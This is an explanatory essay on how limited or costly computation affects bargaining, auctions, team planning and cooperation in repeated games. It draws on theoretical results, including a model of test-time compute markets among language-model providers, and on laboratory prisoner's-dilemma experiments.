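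In the example, suppose the receiver's fallback is equally likely to be 4 or 12, and the first hour of work on the receiver's problem reveals which. Both companies use the same algorithm, so the proposer can find this out by doing that hour of work itself. If it doesn't, its best plan is to spend all four hours on its own problem, which brings 10. Four hours on the joint problem would bring only 8 on average, whether the proposer offers 12 and keeps 8, or offers 4 and keeps 16 half of the time and nothing otherwise.

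The proposer does better if it spends its first hour on the receiver's problem. If the receiver's fallback turns out to be 4, the proposer spends the other three hours on the joint problem, offers 4 and keeps 15. If the fallback is 12, it spends the three hours on its own problem and gets 9, so its average is 12. When the profiles are certain, the proposer already knows the receiver's fallback and has no reason to work on the receiver's problem.

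Planning such a schedule also takes computation. Larson and Sandholm give an algorithm that works back from the deadline through every combination of results the proposer might have seen. If each tree has at most two branches at every point, their upper bound on the running time is proportional to 8^(T²), where T is the number of computing steps. This factor is about 3 × 10^14 for four steps and 2 × 10^90 for ten. If the profiles are certain and only the deadline is unknown, the bound is proportional to T². The model doesn't deduct this planning from the proposer's hours, so, like the other theories, it stops the regress of decisions about how to decide by leaving some effort uncounted.

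### When neither company knows who will make the offer

A company that might be either proposer or receiver has reasons to work on both its own problem and the joint one. Larson and Sandholm show that some games of this kind have an equilibrium only if the companies choose at random what to compute.

For example, suppose the companies have two hours, and a coin toss at the deadline decides who makes the offer. Without computing, each has a fallback of 0. An hour on its own problem gives company A a fallback of 2 and company B a fallback of 6, and a second hour adds nothing. The joint solution is worth 7 after one hour and 11 after two. Each company can spend both hours on the joint problem or split them between the joint problem and its own.

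- **Both work only on the joint problem.** Neither has a fallback, so the winner of the toss keeps all 11 and each company averages 5.5. Company B would rather divide its time. It would then get 7 as proposer and 6 as receiver, an average of 6.5.
- **Both divide their time.** The joint solution is worth 7, less than the two fallbacks together, so there is no deal and company A gets 2. Company A would rather work only on the joint problem. As proposer it could then pay B 6 and keep 5, which gives it an average of at least 2.5.
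- **Only one divides its time.** The other company expects it to have a fallback and will offer enough to cover it. The company that divides its time would receive the same offer if it secretly worked only on the joint problem, and it would have a better joint solution if it won the toss. It would therefore switch.

In every case, at least one company wants to change its plan. Each would like the other to believe it has a fallback, without spending an hour to get one. In equilibrium, neither company can be sure whether the other has one.

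### A shared goal does not make the computation easy

Agents that shared one objective would have no reason to work on fallbacks as bargaining tools, but they might still be unable to compute the best joint plan. As the earlier count of joint actions showed, cooperative optimisation can need far more evaluations than selfish optimisation. The task is even harder when each agent sees only part of the situation.

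In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) give the example of two robots pushing a box. Talking takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so each must often act on its own sensor readings alone. In the formal model, the world is in one of finitely many states. At each step, each robot receives an observation and chooses an action. The two actions, together with chance, determine the next state and a reward that the robots share. A joint plan assigns each robot an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. The problem is to decide whether any joint plan achieves at least a given expected total reward within T steps.

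Even small cases have many joint plans. If each robot has two actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan has to choose an action for each of 31 sequences of observations, counting the empty one at the start. Each robot therefore has 2^31 plans, and two robots have about 4.6 × 10^18 joint plans.

In a longer paper with the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues compare this problem with those a single controller faces. Their results assume fewer steps than states.

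- A controller who always sees the state can find the answer in polynomial time.
- For a controller who sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and its hardest problems probably have no polynomial-time algorithm.
- For two or more agents with separate observations, the problem is NEXP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

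The result for teams holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the exact state. It is also more certain than the results on NP-complete problems or Nash equilibria, which depend on unproved assumptions. Theorists have proved that NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. If NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most theorists believe, even exponential time isn't enough to solve them.

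The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square board, with rules about which tiles may lie side by side or one above the other. On a board with about a million squares on each side, 40 binary digits are enough to specify any of the roughly trillion squares. In the team version, each agent sees the digits of a randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The team is penalized if the agents name different tiles for the same square, break a rule about neighbouring tiles, or put the wrong tile in the top left corner. Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board. Anyone who could tell whether the team has a plan that always avoids the penalty could therefore tell whether a valid tiling exists.

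Communication helps if it is complete. Garrido-Merchán notes that when a channel makes every observation public, the team's problem becomes a single controller's problem again. But the robots may not have time to share everything at every step. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that letting agents communicate, directly or indirectly, did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they studied, although sharing information can improve a team's performance. They also identified easier classes, such as problems where one agent's actions do not affect what happens to the other. For some problems where the team must reach a goal, they give polynomial-time algorithms that find the best plan.

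These theorems show that giving agents a common goal is not enough to make the best joint plan feasible to compute, so a team with little computing time may have to settle for an approximate one. They do not support selfish computing, because two robots with conflicting aims would have the same hidden information and would also have to allow for each other's motives.

### Paying to find out what something is worth

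Bidders in an auction also have to divide their computing between their own problem and other people's. For example, a delivery company bidding for a contract has to work out how the new deliveries would fit into its routes before it knows what the contract is worth.

In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to her should bid exactly that, whatever the others do, so she has no reason to study them. Larson and Sandholm report that Sandholm showed in 1996 that the auction loses this advantage once a bidder can choose whether to do a computation.

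Suppose an item is worth 0 or 10 to a bidder, with equal chance, and she can pay 1 to compute which. If her only rival bids 1, she does best to skip the computation and bid the average value of 5, which gains her 4 on average, compared with 3.5 if she computes. If the rival bids 5, she gains nothing without the computation and 1.5 on average with it. If the rival bids 9, computing would lose her 0.5 on average, so she again does best to skip it. Whether she should compute the item's value therefore depends on what she expects the rival to bid.

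She may even find it worthwhile to compute the rival's valuation. Larson and Sandholm call this strong strategic computation in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*. They prove that it can occur in equilibrium even in an English auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left and the bidding gives bidders information about each other without their having to compute it.

The free information can come too late. Suppose an item is worth 0 or 50 to a bidder and 20 or 60 to her rival, all with equal chance. The rival knows his own value. The bidder can pay 5 to compute her value and 1 to compute his. She has three plans to consider:

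- She pays 5 for her own value at the start. One time in four, the item is worth 50 to her and 20 to the rival, and she wins it with a gain of 30. Her average gain after the payment is 2.5.
- She computes nothing and drops out if the price passes 20. Half of the time the rival drops out at 20, and she wins an item that is worth 25 on average. This plan also brings 2.5.
- She first pays 1 for the rival's value. If it is 60 she leaves, since she could not gain by outbidding him. If it is 20, she pays 5 for her own value and bids on only if it is 50. This plan brings 4.

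Larson and Sandholm also compared charging bidders for computation with giving them free computation and a deadline. The table shows whether studying a rival's valuation can be worthwhile in single-item auctions. In a first-price auction the highest bidder pays her own bid, and in a Dutch auction the price falls until someone accepts it.

| Auction | Bidders know their values | Free computing with a deadline | Charged computing |
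|---|---|---|---|
| **Vickrey or English** | Never | Never | Sometimes |
| **First-price or Dutch** | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Whether a theorist limits computation or charges for it therefore changes the advice to bidders in Vickrey and English auctions. With free computing and a deadline, a bidder in a Vickrey auction is in much the same position as the receiver in the delivery example, and does best to spend all her time on her own valuation. (In the Vickrey auction, charged bidders compute their rivals' valuations only if the results of computing are uncertain.)

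### What selfish computing costs a group of bidders

In *Miscomputing Ratio*, Larson and Sandholm measured how much bidders lose when each decides what to compute. They imagined a controller who assigns everyone's computing to maximize total utility but lets the bidders bid selfishly. The ratio is the total utility under the controller divided by the total utility in the worst equilibrium without one.

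In a Vickrey auction with free computing and deadlines, every bidder computes her own valuation for as long as she can. If two bidders end up with valuations of 100 and 99, the first wins, pays 99 and gains 1. A controller would have let only the first bidder compute, so the second would have bid 0 and the first would have gained 100, which is 100 times as much. This ratio has no upper limit, because the two valuations can be arbitrarily close.

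This is less bad than it sounds, because the missing 99 goes to the seller. If the total includes the seller's income, it is 100 with or without the controller, and the ratio is 1. Selfish computing in this case only changes who gets the money.

A small charge for computing can benefit the bidders as much as the controller does. Suppose computing a valuation costs 0.5 and both bidders know the performance profiles. The second bidder can foresee that she would lose, so she doesn't compute. The first computes, pays nothing for the item and gains 99.5. The charge has to be small because at 2, the first bidder would not compute if she expected the second to, and the item could go to the bidder who values it less. Even a well-chosen charge helps the bidders at the seller's expense.

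### When looking further ahead helps everyone

Giving each player more computation can raise or lower the players' total utility. In *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2012) studied players who search a fixed number of moves ahead, much as chess programs do. A player who looks one move ahead considers only the immediate effect of her move, so if no player wants to change her move, they are at a Nash equilibrium. A player who looks two moves ahead also considers how someone will react.

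The effect is easy to calculate for two firms that choose how much of the same good to produce, if the price is 1 minus their total output and production costs nothing. Firms that look one move ahead each produce 1/3. If each firm also counts the profit it will make after its rival's reply, both produce 3/8, because each expects the other to cut back in response to its own expansion. Total output rises by 12.5%, and the combined gains of buyers and firms rise by 5.5%. Buyers benefit, but each firm's profit falls from about 0.111 to 0.094. Mirrokni and colleagues found that looking two moves ahead is best for society in this game. If only one firm looks further ahead, it can become a market leader to which the other firm adapts.

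Results for other games differ. In auctions for advertising space next to search results, bidders who look one move ahead can reach equilibria that achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total value, while looking two moves ahead guarantees at least a fixed share. In a game where players share the cost of building a network, the guarantee improves as they look further ahead, and players can come to cooperate without coordinating. For drivers choosing routes through traffic, looking one or two moves ahead gives similar guarantees.

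In a class of resource-sharing games called basic-utility games, players who look one move ahead always achieve at least a fixed share of the best possible total utility, but players who look two moves ahead can end up with almost none of it. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often the bad outcomes would occur, but they rule out the claim that a group always does better when each member computes more for itself.

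### A market that sells computation

Language models often give better answers if they do more computing on each question, for example by writing out longer reasoning or generating several answers and picking one. Developers call this test-time compute, and the companies that provide it typically charge users for it. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which these companies are the players, and each chooses how much test-time compute to use on a given type of task. A company's profit per question rises with the amount of compute it uses, but users compare the quality of the answers with the price.

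The first theorem is that such a market always has a Nash equilibrium in which no provider randomises. As in the potential games described earlier, a single function rises whenever one provider increases its own profit by changing its strategy, so a series of such changes must end in an equilibrium.

Artola Velasco and colleagues then show that the equilibrium is not always the social optimum, the choice with the largest sum of users' gains and providers' profits. In their example, users value each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and providers charge 25% more than their costs. One provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. Its only rival is so much worse that users choose this provider either way. The 70% answer is worth $1.40 to users, for a total gain of $1.15 after costs, while the 90% answer is worth $1.80, for a total gain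 of $0.80. But the provider sells the 90% answer because it earns 25 cents on it, compared with about 6 cents on the other.

They also simulated markets with small open models answering school mathematics questions. With nine providers, the best achievable total was 1.19 times the total in equilibrium, so competition lost about 16% of the possible gains. With three providers of reasoning models, the loss was only about 0.6%. These figures depend on an assumed profit margin and an assumed value for each correct answer, and nobody has yet measured the loss in a real market.

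Their remedy is an auction in which each provider bids a quality and a price. The provider whose quality exceeds its price by the most wins, and the user pays it an amount that leaves her with the same gain the second-best bid offered. A provider's own price then affects whether it wins but not what it receives. Each provider therefore does best by choosing the amount of computing that maximises quality minus cost and bidding its true cost, which produces the social optimum.

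However, the largest total may not be the best result for users. In the example, the rival can offer 50% accuracy at a cost of $0.50, so the user would gain $0.50 in the auction, less than the $0.55 she gains in the ordinary market. The winning provider's profit would rise from $0.25 to $0.65. But in the simulation with nine providers, the auction raised users' gains by 29% and lowered providers' profits by 28%. The auction also needs a platform that can check answer quality, and providers might collude because the winner's payment depends on the other bids.

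## Does limited computation lead to cooperation or to exploitation?

If neither player can count the rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither can plan to defect in the last one, so limits on computation can sustain cooperation. But if one player can compute much more than the other, she may learn to predict and exploit him. Theorists have proved versions of both claims, though for different games.

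### Predicting a smaller machine

Matching pennies is a simple game for studying exploitation. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1, and the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. A player who chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability averages 0 whatever the opponent does. A player who doesn't randomise can guarantee only −1 per round, because an opponent who can predict her choices can win every time.

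In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) studied two players who repeat a zero-sum game forever, each using a finite automaton of limited size. He proved that a player with a large enough machine can hold an opponent with a smaller one to the payoff the opponent could guarantee without randomising. In matching pennies, the larger machine eventually wins every round. It compares the opponent's moves with those of every machine the opponent could be using, and once it has identified the right one, it always makes the winning reply. There are about 10^23 machines with ten states, so this method needs up to 10^24 states to beat all of them.

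Neyman describes a method that needs far fewer. The larger machine guesses the smaller one's next ten moves and plays the winning reply to each. If a guess is wrong, it starts again with ten new guesses. If all ten are right, the smaller machine, which has only ten states, must have returned to an earlier one. The larger machine then guesses where the cycle began and repeats its replies from that point. On average, at least one attempt in 10,240 gets all of these guesses right. A machine with 512,000 states has room for 51,200 attempts, so it has a chance of over 99% of eventually winning every round. For each state the smaller machine adds, the larger one has to roughly double in size.

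### Why a moderate advantage is worth little

Ben-Porath's main theorem is that a larger machine gains almost nothing in the long run if its size is subexponential in the size of the smaller one. This holds even if the larger machine's size is the square or cube of the smaller one's, as long as both are large.

The player with fewer states can defend herself by tossing a coin before the game starts. Suppose she has 1,000 states and her opponent has a million. She tosses the coin 1,000 times and builds a machine that plays the results in order, over and over. If his machine starts a cycle in a particular state, the chance that it predicts more than 600 of the 1,000 tosses correctly is less than one in a billion. The chance that it does so from at least one of its million states is therefore less than 0.1%. If it can't do so from any of them, he wins at most 60% of the rounds in every cycle.

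The player with the larger machine can't memorise the sequence the first time he sees it, because there are 2^1000 possible sequences and his machine would need different states for each. If his machine has 100 million states and the smaller one has 10,000, the chance that he ever wins more than 60% of a cycle is below 10^−78.

This defence depends on randomising. Ben-Porath limits only the machines, so players can pick a machine at random and there is no limit on how well they choose it. If randomising lowered a player's utility, as it does in some of Halpern and Pass's games, the defence might not be worthwhile. The exploitation theorem also makes a demanding assumption, that the game lasts long enough. In the example with ten states, the larger machine may need about five million rounds to make all its attempts.

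A smaller advantage can matter when there are three players. Neyman gives a game in which two players can hold the third to an average payoff of 5 if they randomise separately, but to 4 if they coordinate their random choices. If their machines are large enough compared with his, they can follow a fixed joint sequence of actions that he cannot predict. When all the machines are large, theirs are large enough if they have the square of his number of states.

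### Unequal players in the prisoner's dilemma

The exploitation theorem does not give a larger machine this power in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who always defects is guaranteed at least −3, even against an opponent who predicts her every move, and randomising could not guarantee her more. Ben-Porath's results for general games also imply that two large machines of unequal size can cooperate in equilibrium in the infinitely repeated game, provided the larger one's size is subexponential in the smaller one's.

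A player with more memory can still gain a little if the game has a known end. Halpern and Pass consider a case in which using memory lowers only one player's utility. In a long enough game, it is an equilibrium for this player to play tit for tat while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over 100 rounds, before discounting, the player who defects scores 302 and the tit-for-tat player scores 292. The player with more memory does exploit the other, but both do far better than two perfect optimisers, who would score −300 each.

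### Where more computation pays directly

In other games, the advantage can be much larger. *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks* (Benthall and Chuang, 2012) describes a game in which two players see a random string of zeros and ones and win a prize for stating how many ones it contains. They split the prize if both are right. One player has time to read the whole string, while the other must answer within a fixed time, however long the string is. If the string has 100 digits and the second player guesses 50, he is right about 8% of the time and wins about 4% of the prize on average.

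In the other example, chance picks a zero-sum game that treats both players alike. The first player has time to find an equilibrium strategy for any such game, but the second doesn't have time to find a best reply in some of them. The first player's expected payoff is therefore at least zero in every game and positive in some, so it is positive overall. The proof does not show how large it is, and it could be tiny if the second player fails only in rare games.

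A player can also exploit an opponent who looks only a few moves ahead. Suppose she can play safe for a result of 0 or offer a pawn as bait. An opponent who looks far enough ahead declines the pawn, and the wasted move leaves her with −1. A short-sighted opponent takes it and later loses his queen for a rook and a pawn's worth of position, which leaves her with 3. A perfect optimiser who assumed a perfect opponent would never offer the pawn. But offering it is better on average than playing safe if the chance that the opponent is short-sighted is more than one in four.

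Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem in games with hidden information. They found that a player with limited lookahead can often do as well as a perfect optimiser if her evaluation function gives positions their equilibrium values, but they proved that this is not always enough. Exploiting her therefore depends on errors in her evaluation as well as on her short horizon, and the stronger player has to know something about both.

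### When being limited is an advantage

A limited player may be able to make demands that a more flexible player could not. *Bounded versus unbounded rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies a repeated game between a finite automaton and a player with unlimited computing power. It considers only connected automata, which the opponent can steer from any state to any other. Tit for tat is connected, but the grim strategy is not, because it never leaves its defecting state.

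The unlimited player can experiment against a connected machine without doing permanent damage. She can work out which machine she faces and then play the best reply. Since only the long-run average counts, the experiments don't reduce her payoff. Gilboa and Samet showed that she has a dominant strategy. In some games, the limited player can use the fact that she has one to "blackmail" her.

The following machine does so in the prisoner's dilemma. It starts in state 1.

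| State | Machine's move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | Defect | 1 | 3 |
| **3** | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| **4** | Defect | 1 | 3 |

If the unlimited player always cooperates, she gets 3 and −5 in alternate rounds, for an average of −1, while the machine gets 3 and 5 and averages 4. If she defects when the machine cooperates, she must then cooperate twice while it defects before it cooperates again, so she gets 5, −5 and −5, an average of about −1.67. If she always defects, she averages −3. Her best reply is therefore to always cooperate, even though the machine gets more.

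The machine's owner benefits because the machine cannot lower its demand when the other player refuses. The unlimited player cannot make a similar threat, since her opponent knows that she will adapt to whatever machine he picks. The advantage disappears if both players are equally inflexible. When two of these machines meet, they cooperate in the first round and defect in every round after that.

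In a zero-sum game, however, flexibility is an advantage. Gilboa and Samet showed that the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton to the payoff it can guarantee on its own. In matching pennies, she can eventually win every round. How well each player does therefore depends on the game, because a commitment is useful only if the opponent gains by giving in to it.

### What people do in the laboratory

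In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel tested how people play when they know the number of rounds. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, each game with a new, randomly chosen partner. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points per round and mutual defection 39. In an easy version of the game, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In a difficult version, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

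Embrey and colleagues also calculated how optimistic a player must be about her partner for cooperation to be worth starting. Suppose her partner will either cooperate until someone defects or always defect. In the easy version with eight rounds, cooperating earns her 72 points more than always defecting if her partner is the first kind, and 17 points less if her partner is the second. Cooperation is therefore worth starting if the chance of meeting the first kind is above 19%. The table compares this figure with how often people cooperated.

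| Version | Chance needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, 4 rounds** | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| **Difficult, 8 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

People cooperated more in longer games, which many researchers had attributed to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing an eight-round game with a four-round game whose payoffs were more favourable to cooperation. The eight-round game takes twice as many steps of backward induction, but players need to be equally optimistic about the other player cooperating for cooperation to be worthwhile in both games. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two, which suggests that a longer game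 encourages cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. However, they ran only three sessions of each game, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

The low rates of cooperation in the last round are evidence against explanations based on memory, at least for short games. Players who cannot keep track of the rounds should cooperate in the last round as often as in the round before. These players could see the full history of play on their screens, so they hardly needed to remember the round number. Most of them still began the easy eight-round game by cooperating. Halpern and Pass allow for this, since the penalty for using memory in their model may not support tit for tat in a short game.

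### How cooperation changes with experience

Earlier experiments seemed to give conflicting results on whether people learn to cooperate or to defect. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that defection began earlier as players gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller found that it began later. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed data from 340 participants in five experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games, first-round cooperation rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero.

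Embrey and colleagues explain the disagreement by two kinds of learning. Many beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they learn to cooperate until a chosen round or until their partner defects, whichever comes first, and then to defect for the rest of the game. This raises cooperation in the early rounds. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. Players also learn to defect sooner, because the best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6. Among pairs whose cooperation lasted past the first round, the round in which it most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

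Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated much longer sessions. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% after 1,000 games, though it was still slowly falling. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%. The difference comes mostly from the payoffs, because cooperation also fell rapidly in simulations that gave players from the easy game the difficult payoffs.

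Andrew Mao and colleagues ran a longer experiment, also published in 2017, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. For about a week, the first defection came progressively earlier in the game, and then its timing stabilized. About 40% of the players kept cooperating with cooperative partners even though they lost a significant amount by doing so. If such people are common, cooperation may never unravel completely, however much the other players can compute.

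### Doubt about the other player

Perfect optimisers may also cooperate if they are unsure about each other. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that doubt about a player's options, motives or behaviour can produce cooperation even though the players know when the game ends.

Suppose there is a small chance that a player's partner always plays tit for tat. In the hundred-round game with Halpern and Pass's payoffs, she scores 300 against such a partner by cooperating throughout and −292 by always defecting. If the partner instead always defects, she loses only 2 points, compared with always defecting, if she cooperates once and then defects. It is therefore worth cooperating at first if the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player is more than about one in 300.

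A selfish partner has a reason to cooperate too. If he defects early, he reveals that he isn't a tit-for-tat player, and both players will then defect for the rest of the game. He does better to imitate tit for tat until the end is near. The theory thus predicts that players will cooperate at first and defect in the last few rounds, as people usually do in the laboratory.

This explanation does not require limited computation, but it is compatible with it. If a few players could manage nothing more complicated than tit for tat, they would create the necessary doubt, and players who can compute more would have reason to imitate them. Embrey and colleagues found only modest support for the idea. When they removed the most cooperative players from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster. Players' beliefs also changed a good deal from one game to the next, whereas the theory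 takes their initial beliefs as given.

### Whether evolution preserves cooperation

Axelrod's simulations showed that cooperative strategies can spread when successful strategies become more common. Nachbar (1992), in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argued that this result came from the limited set of strategies Axelrod included. With those strategies, the game had many equilibria in which everyone cooperated and none in which everyone defected.

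In Nachbar's new simulations of the finitely repeated game, cooperation always disappeared in the end, but partial cooperation could last for a long time first. This is probably because defecting earlier gains a player so little. If everyone in a hundred-round game defects only in the last round, each player scores 294. Someone who starts defecting one round earlier scores 296, which is less than 1% more. If strategies spread in proportion to their scores, such a small advantage takes many generations to have much effect.

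A simulation or experiment that stops too soon can therefore make temporary cooperation look permanent. Nachbar's result also depends on which strategies can appear. If no machine in the population can count to the last round, none can start the unravelling of cooperation.

### Telling the explanations apart

Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation by showing players how many rounds remain. This should affect play most in long games, where it is hard to keep count.

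In a 2014 study, Sean Duffy and John Smith varied memory load differently, by asking participants to remember either a two-digit or a seven-digit number while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups. Those with the shorter number moved towards constant defection faster, as expected if limited computation helps to sustain cooperation. But remembering a long number interferes with all kinds of reasoning, so the result does not show that the players lost count of the rounds. Giving players a round counter would test this more directly.

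The explanations make different predictions about three changes to an experiment.

| Explanation | Both players see a round counter | Players learn that their partner is a selfish optimiser | Players play many more games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory is limited or costly** | Last-round defection rises and cooperation unravels | Cooperation continues if the partner's memory is limited too | Cooperation continues |
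| **Players are unsure about each other** | Little change | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation lasts while enough players seem to be conditional cooperators |
| **Players learn slowly** | Little change | Little immediate change | Cooperation gradually disappears |

More than one explanation may be right, so an experiment would need to make these changes separately and together. Researchers could also show the counter to only one player in each pair. If that player mostly waits until the last round to defect, her partner loses little, as in Halpern and Pass's equilibrium. If she defects much earlier, or her partner stops cooperating once he knows she has the counter, unequal computation does more harm than their model predicts.
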